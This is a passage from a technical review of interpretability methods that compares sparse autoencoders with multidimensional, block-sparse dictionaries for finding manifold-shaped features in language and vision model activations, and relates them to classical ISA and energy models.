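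In Llama 3.1 8B, the team trained SAEs of five common designs, with 8 or 16 times as many dictionary vectors as the activation has dimensions. None captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as the team allowed more vectors per manifold, and it levelled off only well beyond the manifold's dimension, which they classify as dilution. Individual vectors responded to limited ranges of a quantity. On the manifold for calendar years, some were active on years with a particular final digit, while others represented the decade. Different SAEs learned different vectors, but on any one manifold their coefficients together gave very similar coordinates. The SAEs therefore preserve the shape, but a researcher who inspects one vector at a time would not see it. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also warn that an SAE can score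 well on standard evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several.

A broad one-dimensional feature can also split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, so splitting alone does not prove that a feature is multidimensional. Peng and colleagues predict that such a parent feature will return in even larger dictionaries, and they found cases of this in two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in their dictionaries of roughly 4,000 vectors also had matches in every larger size they trained, up to 131,072. A tiled circle should behave differently, because a larger dictionary would replace coarse tiles with finer ones and would not be expected to restore the coarse ones. The high match rate suggests that many features, at least in those models, are well described by single directions.

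### Grouping vectors after training

If an SAE has split a feature, clustering its dictionary vectors can sometimes regroup the pieces. Engels and colleagues linked every pair of vectors whose cosine similarity (the inner product of unit vectors) exceeded a threshold, and treated each connected set as a cluster. They also used spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a network of similarities into groups. Linking works well for a finely tiled circle. With 16 evenly spaced vectors, neighbours have a similarity of 0.92, so any threshold below that connects the whole ring, even though opposite vectors have a similarity of −1. But linking fails under capture, where the two vectors that span the plane may be perpendicular and so have a similarity of 0.

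This is one reason why Bhalla and colleagues reject similarity as a general criterion. The other is that two vectors can cover neighbouring parts of a manifold without pointing in similar directions. They use patterns of joint activity instead. Let sᵢ be +1 if vector i is active on an input and −1 if it is not. The pairwise Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, gives a pattern of activity the probability

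p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The field hᵢ accounts for how often vector i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the link between i and j that remains once the activity of all the other vectors is known, and it is zero if there is no such link. Under capture, the couplings within a group are mostly positive, because its vectors are active together. Shattering makes them mostly negative, because the vectors replace one another, and dilution produces a mixture. The method therefore groups vectors by the size of their couplings, whatever the sign.

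Negative couplings are harder to detect than positive ones when features are rare. Suppose a circle is present in 10% of inputs. If two vectors capture it, they are active together in about 10% of inputs, compared with 1% if they were independent. If eight vectors shatter it evenly, each is active in 1.25% of inputs and no two are ever active together. Independent vectors with the same frequency would be active together in about 1.6 of every 10,000 inputs, so distinguishing the two cases takes a large sample. Negative couplings are also ambiguous, because they can arise between unrelated alternatives, such as breeds of dog that rarely appear in the same text.

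Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine Llama dictionary vectors, the top three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings clearly separated the three groups, as did the simpler conditional probability that one vector is active given that another is, but cosine similarity did not. The test is small, and it may disadvantage cosine similarity more than a full clustering would, because three vectors spread around a manifold lack the intermediate vectors that would link them in a chain.

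The Ising method, applied to an entire dictionary without labels, recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unfamiliar group related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. The team still calls grouping after training a workaround, because vectors that respond to several unrelated things blur the patterns of joint activity.

### When ICA followed by grouping is enough

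Signal-processing researchers had already studied a similar approach, which runs ordinary ICA first and then groups the resulting components. Cardoso suspected from numerical experiments that it could solve the ISA problem. In other early experiments, it worked as well as specialised ISA algorithms, and sometimes better. That finding led Szabó and colleagues to the separation theorem mentioned earlier.

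After whitening, both methods search for an orthogonal matrix W that turns a data vector x into coefficients Wx. ICA minimises the sum of the entropies of the individual coefficients, where the entropy H measures how unpredictable a variable is. ISA minimises the sum of the entropies of whole blocks. The theorem requires the coefficients u₁, …, uₘ of each true block to satisfy

H(w₁u₁ + … + wₘuₘ) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + … + wₘ²H(uₘ)

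for all weights whose squares sum to one. Under this condition, no rotation of the data gives a lower total entropy than the true coefficients do. These are therefore among the solutions of ICA, and only the grouping remains:

W_ISA = P·W_ICA

where P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the coefficients. A circularly symmetric block meets the condition with equality, because its coefficient has the same distribution along every direction.

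Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz extend the result to complex coefficients in *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*. In *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the 'Curse of Dimensionality'* (2007), Szabó and Lőrincz describe how to do the grouping without knowing the block sizes or trying every combination. The inequality is sufficient but may not be necessary, and *Towards Nonstationary, Nonparametric Independent Process Analysis with Unknown Source Component Dimensions* (2010) still lists the full extent of Cardoso's conjecture as an open question.

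An SAE does not meet the theorem's conditions on the dictionary. The theorem, like ISA, requires exactly as many coefficients as dimensions, but the smaller Llama SAEs have 32,768 vectors for 4,096 dimensions, eight times as many as the theorem allows. *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution*, by Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, relaxes this requirement only for data with more dimensions than coefficients, which principal component analysis reduces to the case where the two numbers are equal.

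The non-negative coefficients are a separate obstacle. For points on a circle, ICA returns two signed coordinates, while an SAE may return eight non-negative coefficients, and no reordering turns these into the original pair. Multiplying each of the eight by its dictionary vector and adding the results still recovers the point in the plane, but the theorem does not guarantee that any method will find which eight belong together.

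The circle satisfies the entropy condition, so the difficulty comes from the dictionary rather than the shape of the feature. The theorem also assumes that blocks are independent, which depends on the data and may well not hold for text features such as days and months. Even where the theorem holds, cosine similarity cannot show which vectors to group, because they are all perpendicular, as in topographic ICA.

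## Block-sparse dictionaries for network activations

Grouping an SAE's vectors after training means looking for blocks that the training objective ignored. In 2026, several teams built the blocks into the dictionary from the start. Fel and colleagues tested their version, the block-sparse featurizer, on vision models. Like multidimensional ICA, it writes an activation as the sum x = B₁S₁ + … + BₙSₙ, but it has many more blocks than a complete basis allows, and only a few are active for each input. Three other methods from the same year, SASA, SMixAE and MFA, target language models and form their multidimensional units differently.

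### From a prior on blocks to a penalty

Fel and colleagues start from the additive mixture of manifolds and add the assumption that each manifold lies in a linear subspace of b dimensions. A vector S of b coefficients then gives a position on the manifold. Each block has a spike-and-slab prior:

p(S) = (1 − q)·δ(S) + q·u(S)

The spike δ puts probability 1 − q on S = 0, where the block is inactive. The slab u spreads the remaining probability q evenly over a ball of radius R. The blocks are independent, and the activation is their sum plus Gaussian noise of variance σ².

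For a known dictionary, the most probable coefficients follow from adding up log-probabilities. An inactive block contributes log(1 − q). An active block contributes log q − log V, where V is the volume of the ball, and this amount is the same everywhere inside the ball. Activating a block therefore has a fixed cost of log((1 − q)V/q). The noise adds a cost of ‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²) for a reconstruction x̂. Multiplying everything by σ² gives the objective to minimise:

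½‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(number of active blocks), where λ = σ²·log((1 − q)V/q)

For example, let σ be 1, R be 10 and q be 1%. For two-dimensional blocks, V is 314 and λ is 10.3. If a block has orthonormal vectors and does not overlap with other active blocks, activating it lowers the first term by half the squared norm of its coefficients. Coefficients of 3 and 4 lower it by 12.5, so the block is worth activating, but coefficients of 3 and 3 lower it by only 9. With four dimensions, λ rises to 15.4 and the norm has to exceed 5.55 instead of 4.55, so a larger block must explain more of the activation to be worth using.

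The form of the penalty depends on the slab. A Gaussian slab adds a penalty on the squared norm of each active block. Without the spike, and with the exponential density of ISA, the same calculation gives the sum of block norms. In all these cases the penalty depends on a block only through its norm, as in ISA.

The penalty fits the assumed prior, but activations may not follow that prior. Activations on a circle, for instance, occupy only a thin part of the ball, while the slab spreads probability evenly over all of it. The exact value of λ also has little meaning, because it comes from comparing the probability of the spike with the density of the slab, and that density depends on the units. Measuring the same activations in smaller units increases V and makes the penalty larger relative to the error. Fel and colleagues present the mixture of manifolds as a hypothesis, and in practice they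 set the number of active blocks directly or tune the penalty.

### Three encoders

Finding the best set of active blocks is NP-hard in general, so the team tried three approximations. All of them compute the coefficients in a single pass and rebuild the activation with a linear decoder:

| Version | Coefficients | Constraint on the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | top-k(Wx + a) | Limited size of each block's vectors |
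| Grassmannian | top-k(γBᵀx) | Orthonormal vectors within each block |
| Group Lasso | shrink(Wx + a) | None on the angles between vectors |

Here top-k keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero. The Vanilla version learns its encoder W and offset a separately from the dictionary B. The Grassmannian version, named after the space of all subspaces of a given dimension, reuses the dictionary as its encoder and learns a single number, γ, to correct the overall scale. The Group Lasso version adds a penalty on the sum of block norms and applies the matching block soft-threshold, which reduces each block's norm by a learned amount θ and keeps its direction. With θ = 2, a block with outputs 3 and 4 has its norm reduced from 5 to 3, so the outputs become 1.8 and 2.4.

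Suppose two more blocks have outputs (1, 1) and (0, 2.5). The soft-threshold sets the first to zero, because its norm is only 1.41, and shrinks the second to (0, 0.5). The block with output (3, 4) also stays active. Top-k with k = 1 keeps only (3, 4) and leaves it unchanged. The soft-threshold thus lets the number of active blocks vary between inputs, but it shrinks the output of every block that stays active.

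None of the versions uses a ReLU, because two non-negative coefficients cannot represent every point on a circle around the origin. During training, an auxiliary loss trains the k highest-ranked unselected blocks to reconstruct the error left by the selected ones, so that rarely used blocks keep learning.

### Recovering known features

To test dictionaries on data with known features, Fel and colleagues placed 128 artificial features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the rest were curved shapes such as circles, spheres, helices and Swiss rolls. The features' subspaces have about 237 dimensions in total, so they must overlap. Each input was the sum of points from four randomly chosen features. To score a dictionary, the team matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted when the feature was present. They then measured R², the fraction of the variance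 in the feature's contribution that this block alone reproduced.

The three block-sparse versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97. Least squares with the true subspaces, which is close to the best possible, scored 0.99, and a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest coefficients, scored about 0.53. Goodfire, the interpretability company that published the work, points out that the comparison favored the SAE by matching its best directions against a single block. But the comparison used only as many SAE vectors as the feature has dimensions, so an SAE that tiles a circle with eight vectors scores badly even if all eight together reproduce the circle well.

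These data match the model's assumptions very closely. They are noise-free sums of a few features that occur independently, each in a small subspace and all with the same average size. The team also reported each method at its best settings. The test therefore shows that a single-pass encoder can find blocks when they exist, which the derivation does not guarantee, but not whether real activations contain them.

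Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, repeated the experiment with nearly the same artificial data and got less impressive scores. They trained the Grassmannian version with 256 three-dimensional blocks, four of them active, which should suit these features well. They also made a second data set in which some features tended to occur together. The scores are mean R²:

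| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE without grouping | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped after training by the better of two methods | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse dictionary | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Block-sparse dictionaries still scored higher than ordinary SAEs, and correlation between features did not lower their scores. But when the features were independent, grouping an SAE's vectors after training removed much of the difference. The two studies' scores may differ because of training details or because Fel and colleagues searched over more settings.

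The main failure was that a feature sometimes split across two blocks, even though three dimensions were enough for any feature. Over ten training runs from different random starting points, line segments, spheres, helices and tori each almost always ended up in a single block, while other shapes split in some runs. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one run, so none was inherently too hard to fit. Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not prevent splitting. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every feature split.

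Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 split pairs through training. The two blocks in a pair began to specialise in the same feature at about the same time, and their subspaces grew more similar for a while. The subspaces then moved apart until they were nearly at right angles, each covering directions that the other missed. The researchers suggest that a block learns mainly from the inputs that activate it, which reinforces small early differences, but say they don't fully understand the process.

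Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, keeps only the stronger of two blocks with similar subspaces active on each input. Each block therefore has to learn to reconstruct the whole feature alone, which makes the two subspaces more alike. Once they overlap enough, the block that has been stronger more often keeps the feature permanently. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90%. These results suggest that much of the splitting comes from training, since the dictionary could already represent the features.

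A fixed block size causes the opposite problem by merging unrelated features. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw up to three line segments share a three-dimensional block. They tried a dictionary that mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but larger blocks tend to have larger norms and were selected too often. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's size favoured the one-dimensional blocks instead. The right assignment would have had a lower loss, but training did not find it because moving a feature to another block temporarily raises the loss.

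### Mixtures and sums

Fel and colleagues also ran the artificial test on two methods designed for language models. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides activation space into regions with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. To generate an activation, the model picks one region c and draws

x = μ_c + W_c·z + noise

where μ_c is the centre of the region, the columns of W_c are the few directions along which activations vary there, and z is a vector of Gaussian coefficients. The unit is therefore a local cloud with its own centre, whereas the subspaces of a block-sparse dictionary pass through the origin. For a given activation, the model computes how probable each region is, and the reconstruction is an average weighted by these probabilities.

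A mixture differs from a sum of blocks when two features are present together. Suppose one feature contributes (3, 4, 0, 0) and the other (0, 0, 1, 2), and each has its own region centred on the origin. The activation is (3, 4, 1, 2), which two active blocks reproduce exactly. The mixture's weights must add up to one because they express uncertainty about which region produced the activation, although both features are fully present. Weights of one half give (1.5, 2, 0.5, 1), and even the best weights leave a squared error of 4.2, compared with the activation's squared length of 30.

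A mixture could reserve an extra region for each combination of features, but the number of combinations grows quickly, reaching about 10.7 million for 128 features with four active at a time. This explains why MFA scored only 0.38 in the artificial test. When Fel and colleagues added the contributions of its learned subspaces instead of averaging them, the score rose to 0.88. MFA had found useful subspaces but combined them in a way that did not suit the data.

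This objection is strong if activations are sums, but the artificial data were constructed as sums. Shafran and colleagues set out to describe the local geometry of activation space in language models, and a mixture is a reasonable choice if each activation belongs mainly to one region. A mixture can describe a cluster of activations far from the origin with a centre and a few local directions. A block spanning the same directions may need an extra dimension to reach the cluster's centre.

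SMixAE, which Francel proposed in 2026 for discovering manifolds in language models, is closer to a block-sparse dictionary. According to Fel and colleagues, its encoder first computes a larger set of values for each unit (an "expert"), applies a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values, and then compresses these to a few coefficients. It selects experts by comparing the norms of their coefficients across a whole batch of inputs. SMixAE scored 0.71 on the artificial data, and Francel had already reported that it fails on this kind of task. Removing the leaky ReLU and selecting experts separately for each input raised the score to 0.85. Both changes make SMixAE more like the Vanilla version, so the improvement is further evidence that signed coefficients and selection by norm suit additive data.

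### Counting the bits

Real activations come without known features, so Fel and colleagues needed another way to compare dictionaries. Reconstruction error is a poor guide because it falls whenever blocks get larger, more numerous or more active. They used minimum description length, which ranks dictionaries by how many bits it takes to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy:

total bits = indices of active blocks + coefficients + remaining error + share of the dictionary

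To choose the accuracy, they rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, more and more coarsely. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until the retained variance fell to about 80%. Depth estimation required about 90%.

The indices are where blocks save the most compared with an SAE of the same size. Choosing k of n blocks takes log₂ C(n, k) bits, where C(n, k) is the number of possible choices. With blocks of four, a dictionary of 4,096 vectors has 1,024 blocks:

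| Code | Active units | Active coefficients | Index bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of four | 8 of 1,024 | 32 | 65 |
| Single vectors | 32 of 4,096 | 32 | 266 |

Both codes also transmit 32 coefficients. Each takes roughly ½ log₂(1 + v/δ) bits, where v is the coefficient's variance and δ is the error allowed. If v is 15 times δ, each coefficient takes 2 bits and all 32 take 64. The saving of 201 index bits is real only if the right 32 vectors tend to come in eight fixed groups of four. Otherwise, the block code has to activate more blocks or leave a larger error, and both add bits.

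On DINOv3, the Grassmannian version gave its shortest descriptions at block sizes of 2 to 4, and the best size fell slightly as the dictionary grew. The Vanilla version did best at sizes of 1 to 3, so in some settings larger blocks were no better than single directions. The Group Lasso version tolerated the largest blocks but left more error. Fel and colleagues caution that the minima in description length are shallow, and they are more confident that blocks help in general than that any particular size is best.

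The comparison behind these results differs from the one in the table. The team varied the block size but fixed the number of blocks and the number of active blocks, so the number of bits needed to identify the active blocks stayed the same. A dictionary with blocks of three therefore had three times as many vectors and active coefficients as the SAE. The description length includes the bits for both, so the comparison is legitimate, but the advantage came from saving more bits on the remaining error than the extra coefficients and vectors added. Comparing the best block dictionary with the best SAE of any size would be a stricter test.

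### How many dimensions a feature uses

A block may not use all its dimensions. Fel and colleagues measured this with the stable rank, the total variance of a block's coefficients divided by their variance along the strongest direction. On DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off near 3, even in blocks of 16. They conclude that the model's features are roughly three-dimensional on average.

A block with a stable rank of 3 can still have many weaker dimensions. If one direction of a 16-dimensional block has a third of the variance and the other 15 share the rest equally, the stable rank is 3, but the effective rank, which depends on how evenly the variance is spread, is about 11.5. Measured by effective rank, the 16-dimensional blocks of the Vanilla and Grassmannian versions used around 10 dimensions, and those of the Group Lasso version used fewer than 3. The estimate of three dimensions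 therefore describes how strongly a few directions dominate, and the rest of the block may still contain part of the feature.

Fel and colleagues' clearest example of a single feature needs more than three dimensions. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves, each within a limited range of orientations. SAE vectors divide up the orientations similarly, but Fel and colleagues found one 16-dimensional block that stayed active for all of them. As they turned an artificial curve through 360°, the block's contribution traced a closed loop.

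They split this loop into Fourier modes, which go round once, twice or more per full turn of the curve. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second mode is the same for a curve and its 180° rotation, which may explain why earlier researchers found some neurons that respond equally to both. Because Fourier analysis can break any loop into modes, they tested what noise would produce by feeding the block an input containing only the first mode plus noise with as much energy as the original's other modes. The second and third modes then accounted for about 0.04% of the variance each, so the higher modes are real structure in the network's response.

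Orientation is a single number, but the three modes need six dimensions, two for each mode. If each mode's variance is equal in its two dimensions, a three-dimensional block could contain at most about 68% of the variance. The block size that gives the shortest description of DINOv3 would therefore probably split this feature across several blocks.

### Finding and using blocks in vision models

Fel and colleagues looked for physical properties in DINOv3 by rendering twelve three-dimensional models, including a bunny and a teapot, with the sun in different positions. They ranked the blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting. One block followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another followed the amount of shadow the object cast. Both were active for all twelve objects. The norm of the sunlight block matched the true brightness curve at every height of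 the sun.

That is good evidence that the block represents lighting independently of the object, although the team chose and tested the block on the same renderings. It is weaker evidence that representing lighting requires a block, because the block's norm is one number and a single direction might have tracked brightness too. The coordinates inside the block also ordered the parts of an image by how brightly lit they were, but the team did not report the same lighting test for an SAE.

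They also compared blocks and SAE vectors as detectors of ImageNet classes. The best block for a class usually detected it more accurately than the best SAE vector, and the advantage grew with block size. Some of this advantage may come from extra fitting, because they fitted the direction within each block that best separated the class from other images, whereas an SAE vector has only one direction. Block activity was also spatially smoother. With 64 active blocks of four dimensions, maps of where features occurred in an image varied about five times less between neighbouring patches than an SAE's maps.

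In the image generator SDXL, the team set a block to chosen values during generation. Changing the position within a block for pretzels, hats or coffee produced different versions of the same subject. To stay near values that occur naturally, they fitted a Kohonen self-organising map to the block's contributions and moved along its grid. The results are pictures without a numerical comparison, but they show that the position within a block affects the output.

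Jerpelea and Ananthram report mixed results on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Using artificial images, they found blocks for colour, position, orientation, frequency and shape. Removing or adding blocks changed the features they represented, but most features were spread over several blocks, so the researchers had to remove quite a few at once to see an effect. They had seen the same splitting in artificial data.

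Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a block has a consistent meaning, either. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses information about objects to guide how blocks are learned. In a comparison of all 75 blocks from each of four matched methods, the guided version had the most coherent blocks across images, including one that responded to baseball gloves.

### Blocks in language models

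Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) developed a similar dictionary for language models, called SASA, in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its encoder Wₖ computes the coefficients of block k, and SASA keeps the blocks with the largest norms. It differs from the Vanilla version mainly by penalising the nuclear norm of BₖWₖ, the matrix that turns an activation into the block's contribution. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. Penalising it shrinks weak directions, so a block can use fewer dimensions than it has.

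They prove that this objective favours keeping a feature whole in a simple case. If the data consist of one feature spread evenly over a sphere, and the penalty is not too large, every optimal solution sends almost all inputs to a single block that spans the feature's subspace. They also prove that the ordinary SAE penalty favours splitting the feature, since adding another vector inside the subspace lowers the expected loss even when the existing vectors already span it.

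The proof does not cover several features at once. For that case, Dalili and Mahdavi cite an older result, which guarantees that an iterative algorithm can identify s active blocks if the cosine between any two vectors from different blocks is below 1/(2s − 1), or 0.053 for 10 active blocks. In a trained SASA with 10 active blocks, they measured the largest cosine for each pair of frequently used blocks, and the median was 0.131. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so SASA may still select the right blocks, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

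In the main experiment, they trained SASA on GPT-2 with 4,096 six-dimensional blocks, 20 of them active. They compared it with three types of SAE that had the same number of vectors and about 120 active coefficients. One measure was absorption, which occurs when the coefficients that normally represent a feature are weak or inactive and others take their place. They measured it for the first letter of a word and for ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours.

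| Measure | SASA | Best SAE on that measure |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption of first letters | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Absorption of concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the family member, up to 6 vectors | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Identifying the family member, up to 24 vectors | 94.8% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

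The identification test is the most relevant to multidimensional features. It takes a block chosen because it detects a general category, such as weekdays, and checks whether the block's coefficients also reveal which weekday the text mentions. SASA's advantage on this test shrank when the classifier could use 24 vectors, as one would expect if SAEs keep the same information but spread it across more vectors.

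The absorption results are less clear. For concept families, the team scored a whole SASA block against a single SAE vector, and a larger unit is less likely to miss part of a family. When they reduced the blocks to two dimensions, absorption of families rose to 43.4%, close to the best SAE. For first letters, the team avoided this problem by scoring individual coefficients for every method, but the ranking depended on the settings. With about 60 active coefficients, one SAE had slightly less absorption than SASA (9.1% against 10.7%).

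SASA's nuclear-norm penalty only partly solves the problem of fixed block sizes. In artificial data with known features, it reduced the effective rank of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still well above the true dimension of 1. Blocks matched to eight-dimensional features stayed near 8.

In Mistral 7B, a single block contained the months arranged in a circle in calendar order. Dalili and Mahdavi used prompts that required the model to repeat a month from an earlier sentence. Removing the part of the activation in the block's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. In prompts where that probability started at 5.6%, adding a vector from the block raised it to as much as 78.7%, while control vectors never raised it above 8.3%. Results for weekdays were similar. The model uses these subspaces, but the measure combined all twelve months,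 so it does not show whether the position on the circle determines which month the model names.

One GPT-2 block responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in a separate region of the block. The block may be a useful representation of time, or training may have merged several features. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity applied directly to language or video would fit poorly, because features there may be hierarchical or change over time. A dictionary of separate blocks can express that weekdays and months are both kinds of date only by placing them in the same block.

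SASA's results show that blocks can nonetheless be useful in language models. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends the method to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It reports blocks for perception, language, the robot's posture and progress through a task, and finds that they capture the geometry of these features better than single directions do. Single directions also ignore order in time, so the comparison does not show whether a dictionary designed for sequences would do better still.

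## How far the image models and the activation models are the same idea

Fel and colleagues describe block sparsity as "the modern, learned form of a classical idea in visual neuroscience", that a coordinated group of neurons carries a visual feature. They trace their blocks to ISA and the energy model, and call the complex cell the natural neural counterpart of a block. Kohonen's network and ISA also learned their subspaces from data, so "learned" does little to distinguish block sparsity from the older models. Whether block sparsity is otherwise a modern form of the same idea depends on what the image models and the activation models each assume.

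| Model | Dictionary | Data | Penalty | Block size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISA | Complete | Whitened image patches | Sum of block norms | 2 or 4 by hand, 16 to 32 by likelihood |
| Topographic ICA | Complete | Whitened image patches | Sum of neighbourhood norms | Overlapping squares of 9 or 25 |
| Complex-valued sparse coding | Twice overcomplete | Whitened film frames | Sum of amplitudes, plus their squared changes over time | 2 |
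| Block-sparse featurizer | Many times overcomplete | Rescaled activations | Number of active blocks, or sum of block norms | 1 to 32 tried, 2 to 4 best for the Grassmannian version |

### One penalty, different models

ISA is a limiting case of the Group Lasso objective, which adds half the squared reconstruction error to λ times the sum of the coefficients' block norms. If the data are whitened and the dictionary is complete and orthonormal, the best coefficients approach the plain filter outputs as λ approaches zero. The error shrinks faster than the penalty, so the objective reduces to λ times the sum of the outputs' block norms, which is the sum ISA minimises.

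Both models also measure a block by its Euclidean norm. Fel and colleagues derive this from symmetry. Rotating the axes inside a block does not change the feature, so it must not change the penalty, and only functions of the Euclidean norm are unchanged by every rotation. Hyvärinen and Köster had reached the same norm by fitting the norm's exponent to photographs. The symmetry argument assumes that a block has no preferred axes. Fitting the exponent tests that assumption, and a similar fit to activations would show whether it holds there too.

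Away from the limiting case, the priors describe very different data. Under the ISA density for a pair, a block is rarely close to zero, with a norm below a tenth of its root-mean-square value in only 2.6% of patches, compared with 1% for a Gaussian pair. In the DINOv3 dictionaries, 8 to 64 blocks out of 4,096 to 32,768 were active at a time, so the average block was exactly zero for more than 98% of activations. The priors also treat large norms differently. A penalty that counts active blocks is the same for a block of norm 10 as for a block of norm 1, while the ISA penalty is ten times as high.

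Overcompleteness also matters because it makes the blocks overlap, so a block can respond to a feature that belongs to another one. A 768-dimensional DINOv3 activation has room for only 256 three-dimensional subspaces at right angles to each other, and the smallest of these dictionaries has 16 times as many blocks. Complex-valued sparse coding, which is also overcomplete, handles the overlap by searching for the coefficients that jointly explain the image. In the earlier example of two overlapping patterns, the search switched off the poorer match. The Grassmannian encoder ranks blocks by their separate responses, so if two blocks may be active, it would keep both unless a third responded more strongly. In this respect it is closer to a bank of energy units than to sparse coding.

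The other difference is that ISA whitens its data, while Fel and colleagues only multiply all activations by a common factor to set their typical length. Whitening gives every ISA block of m filters a mean squared norm of m, so no block has an advantage from its scale. Without whitening, blocks that lie along high-variance directions have larger norms and are selected more often. If one feature's coefficients are ten times as large as another's, omitting the larger feature adds a hundred times as much squared error. The drawback of whitening is that it magnifies directions that contain mostly noise. Hyvärinen and Hoyer dropped the lowest-variance directions before whitening, but a low-variance direction in a network may still matter to later layers.

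### Invariance and keeping the coordinate

A response is invariant to a variable if it stays the same when the variable changes. A code represents a variable if you can recover the variable's value from the code. For example, the coefficient pairs (3, 4) and (−4, 3) both have norm 5, but their angles are 53° and 143°. A complex cell in the energy model responds identically to both pairs. A block-sparse dictionary outputs the pair itself, so its code represents the angle as well as the norm.

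Fel and colleagues present this as a departure from the earlier image models, including the complex-valued one. They say those models pool the direction away to obtain invariance. That is true of the energy model but not of Cadieu and Olshausen's 2008 model, which has an explicit variable for phase and needs it to reconstruct a frame. Cadieu and Olshausen also varied the phase of a single unit to see how the image changed, much as Fel and colleagues later moved through blocks in SDXL. ISA loses no information either, because its filters form an invertible matrix. Hyvärinen and Hoyer discarded the direction only when they compared block norms with complex cells.

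The visual cortex as a whole does not discard phase either, since simple cells are selective for it. In 2008, no one knew whether any neurons represent phase separately from amplitude, and Cadieu and Olshausen suggested looking for cells that behave like their phase units. Fel and colleagues point to hyperacuity, people's ability to see differences in position finer than the spacing of the eye's photoreceptors. The visual system must recover these differences from the graded activity of many cells.

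But a population of cells can represent position without forming a block, if the cells have overlapping receptive fields and each responds to its own small region. Bhalla and colleagues point out that if networks use this strategy, many localised features should tile each manifold, as SAE vectors do. An SAE that covers a circle with eight vectors also represents a feature with a coordinated group of units. The classical idea in its broad form is therefore compatible with both kinds of dictionary, and only the narrower tradition of the energy model and ISA favours subspaces.

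Chen, Paiton and Olshausen (2018), in *The Sparse Manifold Transform*, kept the tiles and learned how they fit together. They treat the Gabor-like vectors of an ordinary sparse dictionary as sample points on a smooth four-dimensional surface, whose coordinates are horizontal position, vertical position, orientation and scale. A matrix P turns the sparse coefficients s(t) of each film frame into a shorter vector β(t) = P·s(t). Learning chooses P to minimise the average of

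‖β(t−1) − 2β(t) + β(t+1)‖²

under a constraint that rules out P = 0. The expression is zero when β moves in a straight line at constant speed. Dictionary vectors that a moving edge activates one after another therefore end up close together in the new space, without any blocks.

This approach can represent several features of the same kind at once, which a block cannot. On a circle of radius one, points at 0° and 120° add up to the same vector as a single point at 60°, so the two cases are indistinguishable in a block that receives only the sum. Chen and colleagues argue that even a small image patch may contain several edges that move differently. In a test with 300 sample points on a disc, two rows of P were enough to locate one moving point, and 21 rows recovered four points together, apart from small shifts. However, the code uses many more active coefficients per feature, and no single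 unit gives the feature's strength.

### Three dimensions or thirty-two

Fel and colleagues say that their average of about three dimensions per feature lies within the range that the classical subspace models assumed. This is true of the sizes that researchers set by hand, which ran from two to about eight, but the sizes that fitted photographs best were 16 to 32.

The figure of three is also a different kind of quantity, a stable rank, which is low when a few directions dominate a block. In ISA, all coefficients are uncorrelated and have variance one, so a block of 16 has a stable rank of 16 regardless of the images. The low values for DINOv3 reflect unequal variances inside the blocks.

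Description length is a better counterpart to ISA's likelihood, since both compare whole models, and it was still shortest with blocks of only two to four dimensions in the Grassmannian version. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two criteria treat extra dimensions. Regrouping an ISA model's 576 filters into larger blocks leaves 576 coefficients, so it adds no penalty. In the DINOv3 comparison, enlarging eight active blocks from 3 to 32 dimensions raises the number of coefficients to transmit from 24 to 256.

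The criteria also differ in how they reward large blocks. ISA's likelihood improves whenever the coefficients in a block vary in strength together, even if the only cause is contrast. The description-length formula encodes each coefficient of an active block separately, as a Gaussian variable with its own fixed variance, so once a block is active, further energy correlation among its coefficients saves no bits. Rescaling an activation doesn't change which blocks the Grassmannian version selects either, because it multiplies every block norm by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. The contrast variation that may have inflated ISA's blocks is therefore unlikely to inflate blocks in these two methods.

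The completeness of the ISA basis may also contribute to the difference between block sizes of 4 and 32. The best block size for DINOv3 fell slightly as the dictionary grew, and Fel and colleagues note that a wide dictionary can cover one feature with several small blocks. A complete basis has far fewer blocks than any dictionary they trained, so this trend suggests larger blocks in ISA, but it is too weak to explain the difference by itself. Scoring both kinds of model with the same criterion on the same data would settle the matter. For now, the agreement with the hand-set sizes is weak evidence that images and activations have features of similar dimension.

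### Addition as a change of phase

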